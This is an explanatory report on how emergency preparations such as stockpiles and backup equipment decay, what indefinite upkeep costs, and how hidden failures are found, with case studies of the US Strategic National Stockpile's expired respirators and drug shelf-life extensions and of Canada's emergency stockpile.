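# How Preparations Against Long-Lasting Risks Decay, and What It Costs to Maintain Them

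## How preparations lose value and what keeping them costs

Emergency preparedness means getting things ready before a disaster. Governments store vaccines and masks, hospitals install backup generators, cities raise levees, fire crews drill, and ministries write plans for pandemics and blackouts. All of these preparations lose value over time. Fuel goes stale, concrete cracks, people forget what they learned or leave for other jobs, and plans still list the phone numbers of officials who retired years ago. Maintaining preparations therefore costs money every year after the initial purchase, for as long as the danger lasts, and for some dangers nobody knows when that will end.

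Several dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) look open-ended in this way. Researchers worry that AI could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that people could lose control of AI systems themselves. Many proposals for coping with these dangers amount to buying something, such as a stockpile or a backup system. How much protection it provides depends on how fast it decays and whether anyone keeps paying to maintain it.

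### What counts as a resilience asset

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, defines societal resilience as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. Resistance makes shocks rarer or milder, absorption keeps critical services running during them, recovery restores those services afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. The report's examples include stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and medical equipment; backup infrastructure that keeps running while engineers isolate infected computers; and offline copies of data that let a ransomware victim rebuild without paying. The report adds that evidence is sparse on how well most such measures work against AI-related harm, so their effectiveness is uncertain even before they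 decay.

A resilience asset is anything that people buy or build in advance so that a society can withstand or recover from a shock, including goods, structures, skills, plans and software. Somebody has to own and look after much of this. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) trace a similar idea to development studies, where some theories make resilience depend on stocks of human, social, financial, natural, physical and political "capital". Their framework would rate a country on, among other things, the depth of its stockpiles of medical countermeasures. They acknowledge that it shows a country at a single moment. This is a serious limitation for goods that expire, since two countries with equally deep stockpiles would get the same mark even if one bought its stock last year and the other a decade ago.

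*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts protective measures by where they interrupt a chain of events: a developer builds an AI capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Governments and companies can step in early by holding a system back or changing what it will do. The paper focuses on later measures, which it calls adaptation. These reduce the expected damage while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They are of three types: avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage that follows the first harm.

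In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to a company's staff, then sells the secrets he steals to a foreign state. For avoidance, the company can make names and contact details hard to find. For defence, it can train staff to spot such messages and let very few of them open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents on its servers so that the buyer cannot trust the stolen files. For attacks on critical infrastructure, remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid.

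An asset's place on this chain affects how soon anyone notices that it has aged. Staff receive suspicious emails every week, so a company finds out fairly quickly whether its training has worn off. Remedies usually sit idle the longest. A hospital's backup generator, for example, is needed only when the main power fails, perhaps once in twenty years.

Bernardi and colleagues also use the word "resilience" more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do, to mean the capacity to keep adapting. This requires repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice, and measuring whether they worked. A country could be resilient in the broader sense because of what it owns today, but in the narrower sense those possessions count for little if nobody is left to revise them.

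### Physical decay and obsolescence

Depreciation is the loss over time of an asset's ability to do its job in an emergency. It includes physical decay, in which the asset wears out, corrodes, spoils or is forgotten. For example, a torch fails when its batteries leak. It also includes obsolescence, in which the threat or the surroundings change while the asset stays the same. A spare phone charger may work as well as when it was bought but be useless because its owner's new phone has a different socket.

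Upkeep means all the recurring spending on storage, inspection, repair, replacement, training and revision that keeps an asset usable. Revision counters obsolescence and is probably the easiest item to leave out of a budget, because an asset can be out of date without showing any wear. Training counters skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice. Owners who postpone repair or renewal that is due build up deferred maintenance.

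Stored goods usually have a shelf life, the period for which a maker or regulator vouches for them, though they may well last longer. To avoid throwing goods away, an owner can rotate them, using them in ordinary business before they expire and buying replacements. Rotation works for surgical gloves but hardly for smallpox vaccine, because hospitals have no use for the vaccine in an ordinary year.

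Economists have studied how machines and buildings age for much longer than how stockpiles age, and their methods can be applied to stockpiles with some care. *Measuring Capital* (2009), the OECD manual that national statisticians use, treats an asset's value as the sum of the income it will yield in future years, with later income counting for less. Depreciation is the fall in that value as the asset ages. An asset can lose value without becoming less useful. A six-month-old car, for example, may run as well as a new one and still sell for 20% less. A levee is not built for resale, so only its usefulness matters in an emergency. Value and usefulness fall at the same rate in one case, when an asset loses a constant share of its usefulness every year, and a single number then describes both. Most empirical work on depreciation assumes this pattern, largely because it simplifies the calculations.

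A resilience asset's replacement rate is the share of its purchase cost that the owner must spend each year to keep it at full strength. A rule of thumb in the OECD manual sets the yearly loss at two divided by the average service life in years, which gives 20% for goods that last ten years and 2% for a structure that lasts a century. The manual warns that no broad body of evidence supports the "two". The rule also covers only ageing, so storage, guards and inspections add to the cost.

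### What indefinite upkeep costs

Suppose an agency buys an asset for a sum C and then spends dC a year, where d is the replacement rate, to keep it at full strength. Two things make a payment t years from now weigh less than a payment today. Money can earn a return in the meantime, at a discount rate r, so a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars now. The danger may also have ended by then, in which case the agency stops paying. If the chance of that is q in any one year, the danger is still there after t years with probability e^(−qt). The payment at time t therefore has an expected present cost of dC·e^(−(r+q)t) for each year's worth of upkeep. Summing over all future time gives dC/(r+q), and with the purchase itself the total is

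C[1 + d/(r + q)]

The number q expresses the risk horizon, or how long people expect a danger to last. A q of 10% means that the danger will last ten more years on average, and a q of zero means that it will never end. There are reasons to set q low for AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and they report that another firm offered to match its performance for a tenth of that two years later. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after publishing them. A capability that keeps getting cheaper and that nobody can recall will not go away by itself, although a particular attack may become harmless once defenders fix the flaw it relied on.

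The same method measures the protection that the money buys. One year of full-strength protection counts as one unit, and later years are discounted at the same rates as the payments. An asset in constant repair then yields 1/(r+q) discounted years of protection. An asset that the agency buys once and never maintains retains e^(−dt) of its strength after t years, so it yields 1/(r+q+d). For a $100 million purchase and a 3% discount rate, the results are as follows.

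| Replacement rate (d) | Yearly chance that the danger ends (q) | Present cost with upkeep | Discounted years of protection with upkeep | Discounted years from a single purchase without upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | $767m | 33.3 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 10% | $254m | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 0 | $167m | 33.3 | 20.0 |
| 2% | 10% | $115m | 7.7 | 6.7 |

For the fast-decaying asset and the endless danger, the $100 million purchase is only 13% of the total cost, and upkeep is the rest. How long the danger lasts also affects the cost far more for assets that decay quickly. If the danger never ends instead of lasting ten years on average, the cost rises by $513 million at a replacement rate of 20%, but by only $51 million at 2%.

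Upkeep extends protection from 4.3 discounted years to 33.3, but it does not lower the cost per year. The single purchase costs $100 million and the maintained asset $767 million, which is $23 million per discounted year in both cases. Capital theory gives the same figure. The OECD manual calculates the yearly cost of using an asset as if its owner bought it in January and sold it in December. The owner would spend $100 million plus 3% interest and recover the $80 million that the asset is still worth, for a net cost of $23 million. Because upkeep adds protection in later years, a country that wants to be safe in thirty years must still be paying for upkeep then.

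If the agency restores only half of what the fast-decaying asset loses each year, the asset's strength still falls by 10% a year. Against an endless danger, it then provides 7.7 discounted years of protection, less than a quarter of what full upkeep provides.

Durability, however, is worth a great deal. An agency can find the most it should pay for a version of the asset that decays at 2% a year, rather than 20%, by setting the formula's total costs for the two versions equal. If the danger never ends, the durable version is worth up to 4.6 times the price of the other. If the danger has a one-in-ten chance of ending each year, the limit drops to 2.2 times.

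All of these figures depend on the discount rate. If the rate is 1% instead of 3%, maintaining the fast-decaying asset forever has a present cost of $2.1 billion; if it is 5%, the cost is $500 million. Discounting years of safety at the same rate as dollars is also a choice, and people who think a life saved in 2060 matters as much as one saved now will want to discount protection at a lower rate than money.

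### Why idle assets fail unseen

The discussion so far has assumed that the owner knows what state the asset is in. That is reasonable for equipment in daily use, such as a refrigerator, because the owner soon notices a breakdown. But a smoke alarm with a dead circuit looks exactly like one that works. Maintenance engineers call this a hidden failure. *Failure Finding*, in the trade magazine Efficient Plant, explains that it affects only protective devices, because operators are bound to notice when any other function fails. The remedy is a readiness test, meaning an inspection, drill or trial that shows whether an idle asset would work if needed. According to NEI Magazine, operators in the US nuclear programme run standby equipment in "surveillance tests" to see whether it works.

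In *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish between safety system downtime that the owner knows about and downtime that the owner doesn't. A hidden fault stays undetected until the next test or the next emergency, whichever comes first. With a typical failure rate of two per million hours and one test a year, they calculate that about 56 years will pass before a test of a single component finds a fault. A sound testing programme therefore normally produces a long run of clean results, which is a poor reason to test less often.

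The cost of infrequent testing is easy to calculate. Let a standby device fail at a constant rate f per year, and let its owner test it every T years. Just after a test the device works. After t years the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−ft). The average of this over the whole interval is the device's unavailability, the chance that an emergency at a random moment finds it dead:

1 − (1 − e^(−fT))/(fT)

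For a device that fails once in ten years on average (f = 0.1), the unavailability is about 5% with yearly tests and 37% with tests every ten years. A device found at the ten-year test to have failed has been out of order for almost six of those years on average. Engineers often use the shortcut fT/2. *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)* (Golay, 2005), a lecture for nuclear engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses it too. The shortcut is accurate for short intervals but too high for long ones, giving 50% instead of 37% for ten-year tests.

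Even the exact formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that every test finds every fault, and that repair takes no time and leaves the device as good as new. Lundteigen and Rausand account for repair time in the case of a safety valve in an undersea oil well. The operator tests the valve every six months, and repairing it takes a month because a rig has to come. The repair time alone leaves the valve out of action 0.6% of the time, on top of the 1.8% that the shortcut gives for undetected faults. If an owner had no spare parts or repair crew, the device would be out of action much more of the time.

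The assumption that tests find every fault is less plausible. Golay's lecture allows for faults that a test does not cover. For instance, a hospital that starts its generator every month without connecting it to the wards never tests the switch between them. In Golay's example, a device that fails on average once in 10,000 hours and is tested every 1,000 hours is unavailable 5% of the time in theory. Including the hours spent on testing and repair raises the figure to 7%. Adding a 2% chance of a fault that the test does not cover raises it to 8.7%, and more frequent testing cannot remove this last increase.

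Testing can also do damage. Golay lists wear, new defects, and technicians who put the equipment back wrongly or take the wrong unit out of service, and he considers human error typically the most important cause of trouble. (He also notes that testing maintains the skills of the people who do it.) So there is a best interval between tests. If c is the average time that a test and any repair take the device out of service, unavailability is lowest when the interval T is about √(2c/f). In his example, that is 716 hours, or roughly a month. For the device that fails once in ten years, with a test that takes it out of service for a day, the formula gives about twelve weeks and could not justify an interval anywhere near ten years.

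### Where the formulas mislead

Both calculations assume constant rates, and economists have long argued about whether replacement happens at a constant rate. The classic defence was that a long chain of replacements settles at a steady share of the stock, however irregular the lives of individual machines. *Towards an Economic Theory of Replacement Investment* (Feldstein and Rothschild, 1974) argues that this is wrong even in the long run, and builds a theory in which interest rates and tax laws affect replacement. This seems right for emergency stocks, because an agency short of money keeps using its old equipment for another year. The replacement rate in its accounts therefore reflects its budget as well as how fast the equipment wears out.

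A constant rate may still be a fair approximation for a large and varied stock. The OECD manual shows that when similar assets retire at different ages, the group as a whole declines smoothly at close to a constant percentage a year, even if each asset on its own does not. Engineering research supports this too. WBDG, an online guide for people who design and run buildings, cites the finding of the maintenance researchers Nowlan and Heap that retiring equipment at a fixed age has little or no effect on the failure rate, whatever the age. A constant rate suits a country's pumps and generators, but not ten million masks that arrived in one order with the same expiry date.

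Such a stock nominally keeps its full strength until its shelf life ends, then loses all of it in a day. If the shelf life is ten years and the agency replaces the entire $100 million stock each time, protection against a permanent danger has a present cost of $386 million. The rule of thumb, which assumes a 20% loss each year, put it at $767 million, so assuming the wrong pattern of decline can double the estimate. But replacing the whole stock at once is politically difficult, because the agency requests almost nothing for nine years and then needs $100 million from a treasury that has become used to small requests.

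Obsolescence causes a deeper problem, because it often comes in jumps. When electronic calculators appeared in the 1960s, electromechanical ones suddenly lost much of their value, though they still worked as well as before. The 1973 oil shock similarly reduced the value of equipment that burned a lot of oil. The OECD manual explains that national accounts exclude such losses from depreciation and record them separately, alongside losses from wars and natural disasters. This is sensible for measuring a normal year's production, but it means that replacement rates taken from official statistics omit these sudden losses.

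These sudden losses can have a large effect. Suppose the slow-decaying asset from the table, which loses 2% of its value a year, also has a 5% chance each year of suddenly becoming worthless because the threat changes, as happens to a test of AI abilities once every new model gets nearly full marks. If the agency notices at once and buys a replacement at the old price, the present cost of permanent protection doubles from $167 million to $333 million. If it doesn't notice and keeps maintaining the useless asset, it still spends $167 million but gets 12.5 discounted years of protection instead of 33.3. Past records would be of little help in predicting such a loss. There is a 61% chance that ten years of data contain none, and in that case the agency's analysts would correctly report that the asset has been losing 2% a year.

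Redundancy helps less than expected because similar assets tend to fail together. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a system with three identical sensors that needs any two to work. They assume that one fault in ten has a common cause and disables all three sensors. These shared faults then account for about 87% of the system's unavailability. Adding a fourth identical sensor would barely reduce that share of the unavailability, but adding a sensor of a different make might.

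The testing formula also assumes that the timing of an emergency is unrelated to the device's condition. This is false when a flood cuts mains power and also disables the backup generator in the basement. It is also false when an attacker who knows the testing schedule waits until just before the next test. At that point, a device on a ten-year schedule has a 63% chance of having failed, compared with the average of 37%.

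## The US Strategic National Stockpile

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of medicines and medical supplies for emergencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set it up in 1999 to prepare for chemical and biological attacks, and has since drawn on it for Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009 and COVID-19. *Inventory Overview*, from HHS's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), lists antibiotics, vaccines, antitoxins, nerve-agent antidotes, treatments for radiation exposure, ventilators and protective equipment. Many of these products have no commercial market.

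The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), has run the stockpile since 2018, when it took over from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Its staff count every product once a year, check quality, inspect packaging and storage conditions, and track the expiry dates of medicines.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) describes how officials decide what to buy for the stockpile. Under procedures from 2014, experts from several agencies review the stock every year. They score each product on how critical it is, how many threats it covers, how well it works, how easily people can use it, and how easy and cheap it is to maintain, so upkeep is supposed to be considered before a purchase. They then recommend a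 quantity for each type of product. Because federal budgeting starts three years ahead, a review of the stock as of March 2016 guided purchases for fiscal year 2019.

ASPR began reorganising the expert group after 2017, and the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019 never took place because nobody was responsible for completing them. For ordinary purchases up to fiscal year 2022, officials relied on an earlier review and on instructions from the head of the agency. The missed reviews may have done little harm for older threats. GAO found that most of the recommended products and quantities were the same in 2015 and 2021. Officials say they keep the recommendations stable so that manufacturers can plan, but the recommendations would also have stayed the same if nobody had been revising them. ASPR adopted new review procedures in June 2024, and GAO now counts its 2022 recommendations as implemented.

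### The masks left over from 2009

Officials told GAO that most of the protective equipment in the stockpile before COVID-19 dated from the response to the 2009 flu pandemic. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2019, HHS placed no order above $1 million for such equipment. In December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting disposable masks whose filters must stop at least 95% of test particles. Officials later set a goal of 300 million, enough for 90 days. At that rate of use, the 2019 stock would have lasted less than four days.

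The main reason was money. Officials said that for many years they had spent much of the budget replacing expired products, which left little for anything else, and masks ranked below drugs and vaccines against anthrax and smallpox. In most years after 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested, so it was not obviously to blame. ASPR officials conceded that the requests did not always reflect what was needed, because the stockpile competed with other priorities inside the department. They also said that they had never designed it to supply every state through a long national emergency. That is a fair defence of the small number of masks, but it does not explain why the masks were so old.

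Many N95s have a shelf life of five years, so masks bought in 2009 or 2010 would typically have expired by about 2015. On February 19, 2020, CDC and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which approves respirators, published guidance on releasing expired N95s to health workers. It named nine models that had kept working in tests. NIOSH had those results only because stockpile managers had spent years asking whether their masks still worked, and it had begun a study in 2017.

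### How well old respirators work

*Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators* (Greenawald, Moore and Yorio, 2020) describes the tests. NIOSH researchers visited ten stockpile sites: one federal, six state, two regional and one county. They collected 3,971 respirators of twelve common models, most of them made between 2003 and 2013. They took 43 respirators from nearly every production lot, using three to measure how hard it was to breathe through them and 40 to test the filter. Ten of the twelve models had a shelf life, and every sample of those ten was past it.

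All 276 respirators in the breathing test passed. In the filter test, 3,619 of 3,695 passed, or 98%. Of the 76 filters that failed, 74 came from three of the 93 lots, all made by Kimberly-Clark in 2007. All 40 filters tested from one of these lots failed, as did 25 from another and nine from the third. A hospital that received boxes from the first lot would have had no working filters.

Because the failures are clustered, testing a small sample from each lot can find them. If 25 of every 40 masks in a lot are bad, testing three has a 95% chance of catching at least one. For the lot with nine failures in 40, testing ten gives a 92% chance. Destructively testing a few masks from each lot would have found nearly all the bad filters in the study. Greenawald and colleagues propose a similar system, in which stockpiles across the country test their stock and share the results with manufacturers.

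The bad filters were a clear case of hidden failure, because visual inspection would not have found them. None of the respirators with a bad filter had visible damage, and all 66 with visible flaws, such as mould or a damaged strap, passed. Mould is still a good reason to throw a mask away.

Storage conditions alone did not explain which masks failed. *Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators, Facility Nine of Ten* (Greenawald, Moore and Yorio, 2020) describes a regional stockpile that had kept its masks in an outdoor trailer for at least seven years. The researchers found crushed and mouldy boxes, and 89.5% of their temperature readings fell outside the manufacturer's recommended range. All 172 masks passed, although they were 15 years old and were the same two Kimberly-Clark models that accounted for nearly all the failures elsewhere, including at a site with temperature control.

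Storage may still matter. The trailer was mostly cold and its humidity never exceeded the recommended limit, whereas about a quarter of the humidity readings at the temperature-controlled site did not meet the recommendation. The researchers also had roughly a year of readings or less from most sites, although the masks had been there much longer. But a third lot of the same model and year passed every filter test at the temperature-controlled site, so differences in manufacture probably matter too. Kimberly-Clark thought the most likely cause was that the material had changed with age. In Canada's emergency stockpile, storage failures were a separate problem.

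A good filter is of little use if air leaks in around the edge. Greenawald, Moore and Yorio (2021), in *Evaluation of Fit and Strap Extension Performance of Stockpiled Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, tested the fit of 293 masks from the temperature-controlled site. About 25 volunteers tried masks from each lot, and each volunteer put the same mask on four times. A fitting passed if the measured concentration of particles outside the mask was more than 100 times the concentration inside.

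| Model | Age of stored masks | Fittings passed, new masks | Fittings passed, stored masks (each lot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M 1860 | 9 to 13 years | 40% | 46%, 42%, 60% |
| 3M 1870 | 9 years | 54% | 64%, 56% |
| 3M 8210 | 13 years | 65% | 63%, 26% |
| 3M 9010 | 13 years | 43% | 49%, 55% |
| Kimberly-Clark 46827 | 12 years | 45% | 6%, 5%, 6% |

Eight of the twelve lots fitted about as well as new masks or better, though new masks passed only half the time. The other four fitted much worse. Nine of the Kimberly-Clark masks had straps that were already broken or that snapped when volunteers put them on. One of the three Kimberly-Clark lots had passed every filter test, but only 6% of its fittings were good enough. The 98% pass rate therefore overstates how many old masks would protect a nurse, and nobody knows by how much, because NIOSH checked fit at only one site.

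The researchers also cannot say for certain that age worsened the fit. The new masks came from different lots and years, so the old ones may have fitted badly from the start. The evidence on loose straps, an obvious possible cause, is mixed. The old Kimberly-Clark masks had slacker straps than new ones, but in the 3M 8210 model the lot that fitted worse had the stiffer straps.

NIOSH does not require N95 masks to have a shelf life. Manufacturers may set one, and some did so only after making the masks in the study. They design N95s as cheap, single-use masks for almost immediate use, so they have little reason to pay for a ten-year storage trial. A mask with a five-year shelf life may therefore last two or three times that long.

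The date still has legal force. Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz (2025), in *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile*, explain that a mask with a manufacturer-set shelf life loses its NIOSH approval when that shelf life ends, and employers may no longer use it where the law requires an approved respirator. NIOSH cannot extend the date. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can permit the use of selected expired models in healthcare, but only in a public health emergency. Expired masks in a ten-year-old stock therefore lack approval, but may become usable again when a pandemic starts. It would be risky to plan on this, since the FDA may not permit a given model and the straps may have deteriorated.

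Reusable respirators last longer, with facepieces that may have a shelf life of ten years, although their filters may still need replacing after five.

### How the government extends the life of drugs

Medicines have a better system, the Shelf-Life Extension Program, which began in 1986 after tests showed that some drugs in military stores remained stable past their expiry dates. The Pentagon administers it, the FDA does the scientific work, and the agencies that own the drugs pay a fee.

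According to FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension*, the products that qualify for extension are mainly approved prescription drugs that the government holds for military or emergency use, that have few ordinary buyers, or that it buys in very large quantities. Examples are nerve-agent antidotes and the antibiotics ciprofloxacin and doxycycline. ASPR says the drugs must also have stayed under federal control in approved storage conditions, and extending their expiration dates must make financial sense compared with replacing them.

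As a drug lot nears its expiry date, stockpile staff send samples to the FDA. The agency's laboratories test whether the drug is still stable, and a separate group in its drug centre analyses the data and decides whether to extend the date. A first extension usually lasts 12 to 24 months. The FDA can then test the lot again and extend the date further. If a lot fails, the staff remove it and buy a replacement.

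The stockpile's managers stopped relabelling boxes with extended expiry dates in 2012, partly because relabelling was slow and expensive and partly because nobody could ship the drugs during it. Healthcare providers now learn the new dates from letters or from ASPR's website. This saves money but has a small weakness. In an emergency, a pharmacist who has not seen the letter may open a box of good antibiotics, find a date that passed three years ago, and think the drugs have expired.

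*Stability profiles of drug products extended beyond labeled expiration dates* (2006) reviews 20 years of tests on 3,005 lots of 122 drugs. The FDA extended 88% of the lots by at least a year, and the average extension was 66 months. Agencies choose which drugs to submit for testing and store them carefully, so the 88% does not apply to all medicines or to those kept in a bathroom cabinet. The extra life also varied widely from lot to lot, as it did for the masks, and the paper concludes that only regular testing of each lot can guarantee quality.

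Suppose the government holds $100 million of an antibiotic with a three-year shelf life, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. It must replace a third of the stock each year, for $33 million. If every lot gets the average extension of five and a half years, the stock lasts eight and a half years and the annual bill falls to about $12 million, plus the cost of testing. At a 3% discount rate, the present cost of buying the stock and maintaining it forever drops from $1.2 billion to about $490 million. Few other measures could cut the replacement rate of an existing stock by almost two thirds. The HHS inspector general reported that CDC used the programme for stockpile drugs when possible.

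The federal Shelf Life Extension Program mostly excludes masks, vaccines and other biological products. The FDA can still extend a vaccine's expiry date when the manufacturer supplies new data. Between June 2021 and April 2022, it extended the refrigerated shelf life of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine from three months to four and a half, then six, nine and finally eleven. The extensions were possible because the company had observed the vaccine for longer. A new product's first expiry date may reflect little more than how long it has been tested.

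The programme is also closed to state and local stockpiles. States can ask the FDA for other help, such as an emergency authorisation or an extension under a 2013 law on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. The FDA can also decide not to enforce the expiry date, but the products then lose a federal protection against lawsuits. A state that buys the same antibiotic as the federal government may therefore have to replace it much sooner.

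This matters more than it used to because many states enlarged their own stockpiles after COVID-19. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024) surveyed all 62 states, cities and territories that receive federal preparedness funding and found that officials wanted federal help managing the larger stocks. It also found that the main federal guidance on using the national stockpile dated from 2014 and did not reflect the 2018 change in who runs it. States have few options for expired masks. Moore and colleagues suggest using them for training, fit testing or protection against smoky air, and otherwise donating, recycling or discarding them.

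### The yearly bill

From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion to buying products for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief funds. Nearly $3.5 billion of this was for products against anthrax and smallpox. GAO reports several reasons for this. Both diseases have long been priorities, and the stockpile holds large quantities of products that expire, including an anthrax vaccine that lasts four years and a smallpox antiviral that lasts seven. If expiry dates are evenly spread, the government must replace 25% of the vaccine and 14% of the antiviral every year. Suppliers also face little competition, which probably raises prices.

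Some of this spending maintains factories as well as stock. In 2016 the expert review identified five products that the government should keep buying so that manufacturers could still make them. Four of these, for anthrax or smallpox, cost $1.7 billion over the seven years, more than a third of all purchases. The US government is the main customer for all four, so if it stopped buying for a few years to save money, there might be no manufacturer ready to supply it later.

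Storage, transport, staff and other running costs came to another $1.6 billion, or about $230 million a year. They take up roughly a third of what the stockpile spends from its own budget. (Other federal funds pay for some of the products.)

The stockpile's regular budget rose from $522 million in fiscal year 2013 to $845 million in 2022. Officials say that "much of" it has gone on maintaining existing stock, but they give no percentage. According to a budget document for 2022, the stockpile needed an estimated $1.8 billion that year, including $672 million for newly developed products that were due to join it. That leaves about $1.1 billion for maintaining existing stock, which is about $280 million more than the entire budget. The estimate is an agency's own and may be generous, but it suggests that upkeep alone could have used the whole budget. One official told GAO that buying all the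 recommended quantities would cost billions more each year.

The stockpile then grew much larger during the COVID-19 pandemic, which left more to maintain. HHS spent $6.1 billion of relief money in 2020 and 2021 on supplies for it, mostly protective equipment and ventilators. By February 2022, the stockpile held 626 million N95s, about 50 times as many as in December 2019, and 158,000 ventilators, up from 19,000.

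The relief money was temporary, but the stockpile needs continuing upkeep. Ventilators need servicing once or twice a year, and in 2022 ASPR expected to sign a five-year contract for storing, maintaining and repairing them at $111 million a year. That is about $700 per ventilator and equal to 13% of the stockpile's 2022 budget. Masks bought in 2020 and 2021 with a five-year shelf life reached the end of it in 2025 and 2026. Keeping 300 million N95s in stock, which is the goal, would mean replacing 60 million a year. At an assumed price of $1 each, that would cost another 7% of the 2022 budget. When GAO asked about this workload, an official said the branch concerned had only two experts on protective equipment.

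### Rotating stock through hospitals

Hospitals use masks every day, so an obvious remedy is to rotate the stockpile's masks through them. Greenawald and colleagues recommend a national rotation system, and Moore and colleagues advise stockpile managers to arrange rotation with nearby medical centres. A 2021 federal strategy also called for moving stock into the commercial market or humanitarian use before it expires. Finland and Switzerland already fund rotation through levies.

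The first obstacle in the United States is legal. ASPR officials told GAO in 2022 that the stockpile had no authority to sell its goods. They had asked Congress for that authority and for permission to spend the proceeds on replacements. Without these, the agency could give masks to hospitals but would have to pay full price for new ones.

Rotation can also cost more than it saves. The stockpile used to pay private suppliers to store some of its goods, but ended those contracts in 2017 because officials found them to be poor value or of little help to preparedness. It resumed the practice during the pandemic, and in 2021 it paid a company $2 million to store and rotate an expensive drug with a short shelf life. Officials said that such arrangements generally cost more than ordinary storage for masks, because masks are cheap and last longer. This is plausible for a federal warehouse that would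 have to ship small batches to thousands of buyers, but less so for a hospital that keeps extra masks in its own storeroom and always uses the oldest first.

Fit is another difficulty, because US workplace rules require employers to retest it whenever a worker switches respirator models. A hospital that accepted whatever respirators the stockpile needed to clear out would have to retest its staff, so the stockpile would need to buy the models that local hospitals already use. Moore and colleagues recommend asking the hospitals first.

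The size of a reserve sets a firmer limit on rotation. If an emergency multiplies the use of masks by k, a 90-day reserve equals about k/4 years of ordinary use. Hospitals can use up masks with a five-year shelf life in time only if k is below 20, even if they take every mask from the reserve. NIOSH reports that orders for protective equipment rose between 10 and 200 times after the first death from Ebola in the United States. A 90-day reserve sized for ten times normal use would last hospitals two and a half years in ordinary times, which is manageable. One sized for 200 times normal use would last 50 years, and most of it would expire. Those orders probably included a good deal of panic buying, but they show that a reserve for an extreme emergency can be too big to rotate.

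Nor can rotation reduce the largest part of the bill, since hospitals have almost no everyday use for anthrax and smallpox products.

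## Canada's emergency health stockpile

The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the National Emergency Strategic Stockpile, Canada's counterpart to the US reserve. It is a network of warehouses that hold vaccines, medical supplies and emergency equipment. According to CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026), the federal government created the stockpile during the Cold War to prepare for a nuclear emergency and later adapted it for disease outbreaks, natural disasters and bioterrorism.

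Auditors have examined the stockpile repeatedly since 2010, so it is possible to see whether the agency fixed problems that it already knew about. Its budget also grew enormously after 2020. In the United States, officials blamed the lack of masks mainly on a shortage of money, and the Canadian record gives some idea of how much money alone can solve. (Amounts below are in Canadian dollars.)

### Warnings before 2020

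In 2010 and again in 2013, the agency's own auditors found significant problems with how the stockpile was managed, SooToday reported. Managers promised to fix them, but according to the House of Commons public accounts committee, they had not fully done so by 2021, when the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, who examines federal agencies for Parliament, reported on the stockpile. Her office's report, *Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices*, concluded that these long-standing problems had left the agency less prepared for COVID-19 than it could have been.

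The 2021 audit covered N95 masks, medical gowns, testing swabs and ventilators. Hogan's deputy told a House of Commons committee that the agency had no rationale for the quantities it held. Hogan said her staff could not rely on the agency's estimate of its stock, CTV News reported. Without a target, an agency cannot tell whether its stock is too small. To budget for replacements, it also has to know how much it holds and when those goods expire.

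The standby-testing formula assumes that faults are repaired soon after a test finds them. Here the tests were internal audits, and problems they found in 2010 were still there when the pandemic began ten years later. More frequent audits would have helped very little, because the delay was in fixing problems the auditors had already reported.

In September 2019, a few months before the pandemic, the agency threw out two million masks as it closed a warehouse in Regina. The government said the masks were reaching the end of their "useful life". The Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which campaigns for lower taxes, calls this incompetence in *Federal government trashed millions worth of PPE before COVID struck*. It points out that the masks had cost 44 cents each and that the government later paid nearly three times as much for new ones.

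The money lost on the masks was trivial, at $880,000. If they had a five-year shelf life, replacing a fifth of them each year would have cost $176,000, less than 4% of the $5 million a year that the agency was investing in the stockpile. Throwing out old masks was defensible, but the agency should have had enough fresh ones to replace them. Even the old ones might have been useful. Federal instructions on N95s warned that expiry could affect performance, but cited high demand and short supply as reasons to use expired masks. In the US tests, almost all the old filters still worked, although some of the masks fitted badly.

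### What improved during the pandemic

Once the pandemic began, the agency got better at assessing what the provinces needed and at buying and distributing equipment. It also adapted its quality checks to handle the much larger volume of goods, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021). Hogan concluded that the agency and two other federal departments had helped to meet the provinces' needs by working around the stockpile's unresolved problems. Such workarounds in a crisis do not fix the underlying systems. The Western Standard reported that the agency later published a comprehensive management plan for the stockpile, in which it admitted that it had been underprepared.

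In February 2026 an agency official told the House of Commons health committee that the stockpile's staff had grown from 34 before the pandemic to about 100, and yearly investment in it from $5 million to more than $220 million. The official answered yes when asked whether Canadians could feel secure in the stockpile.

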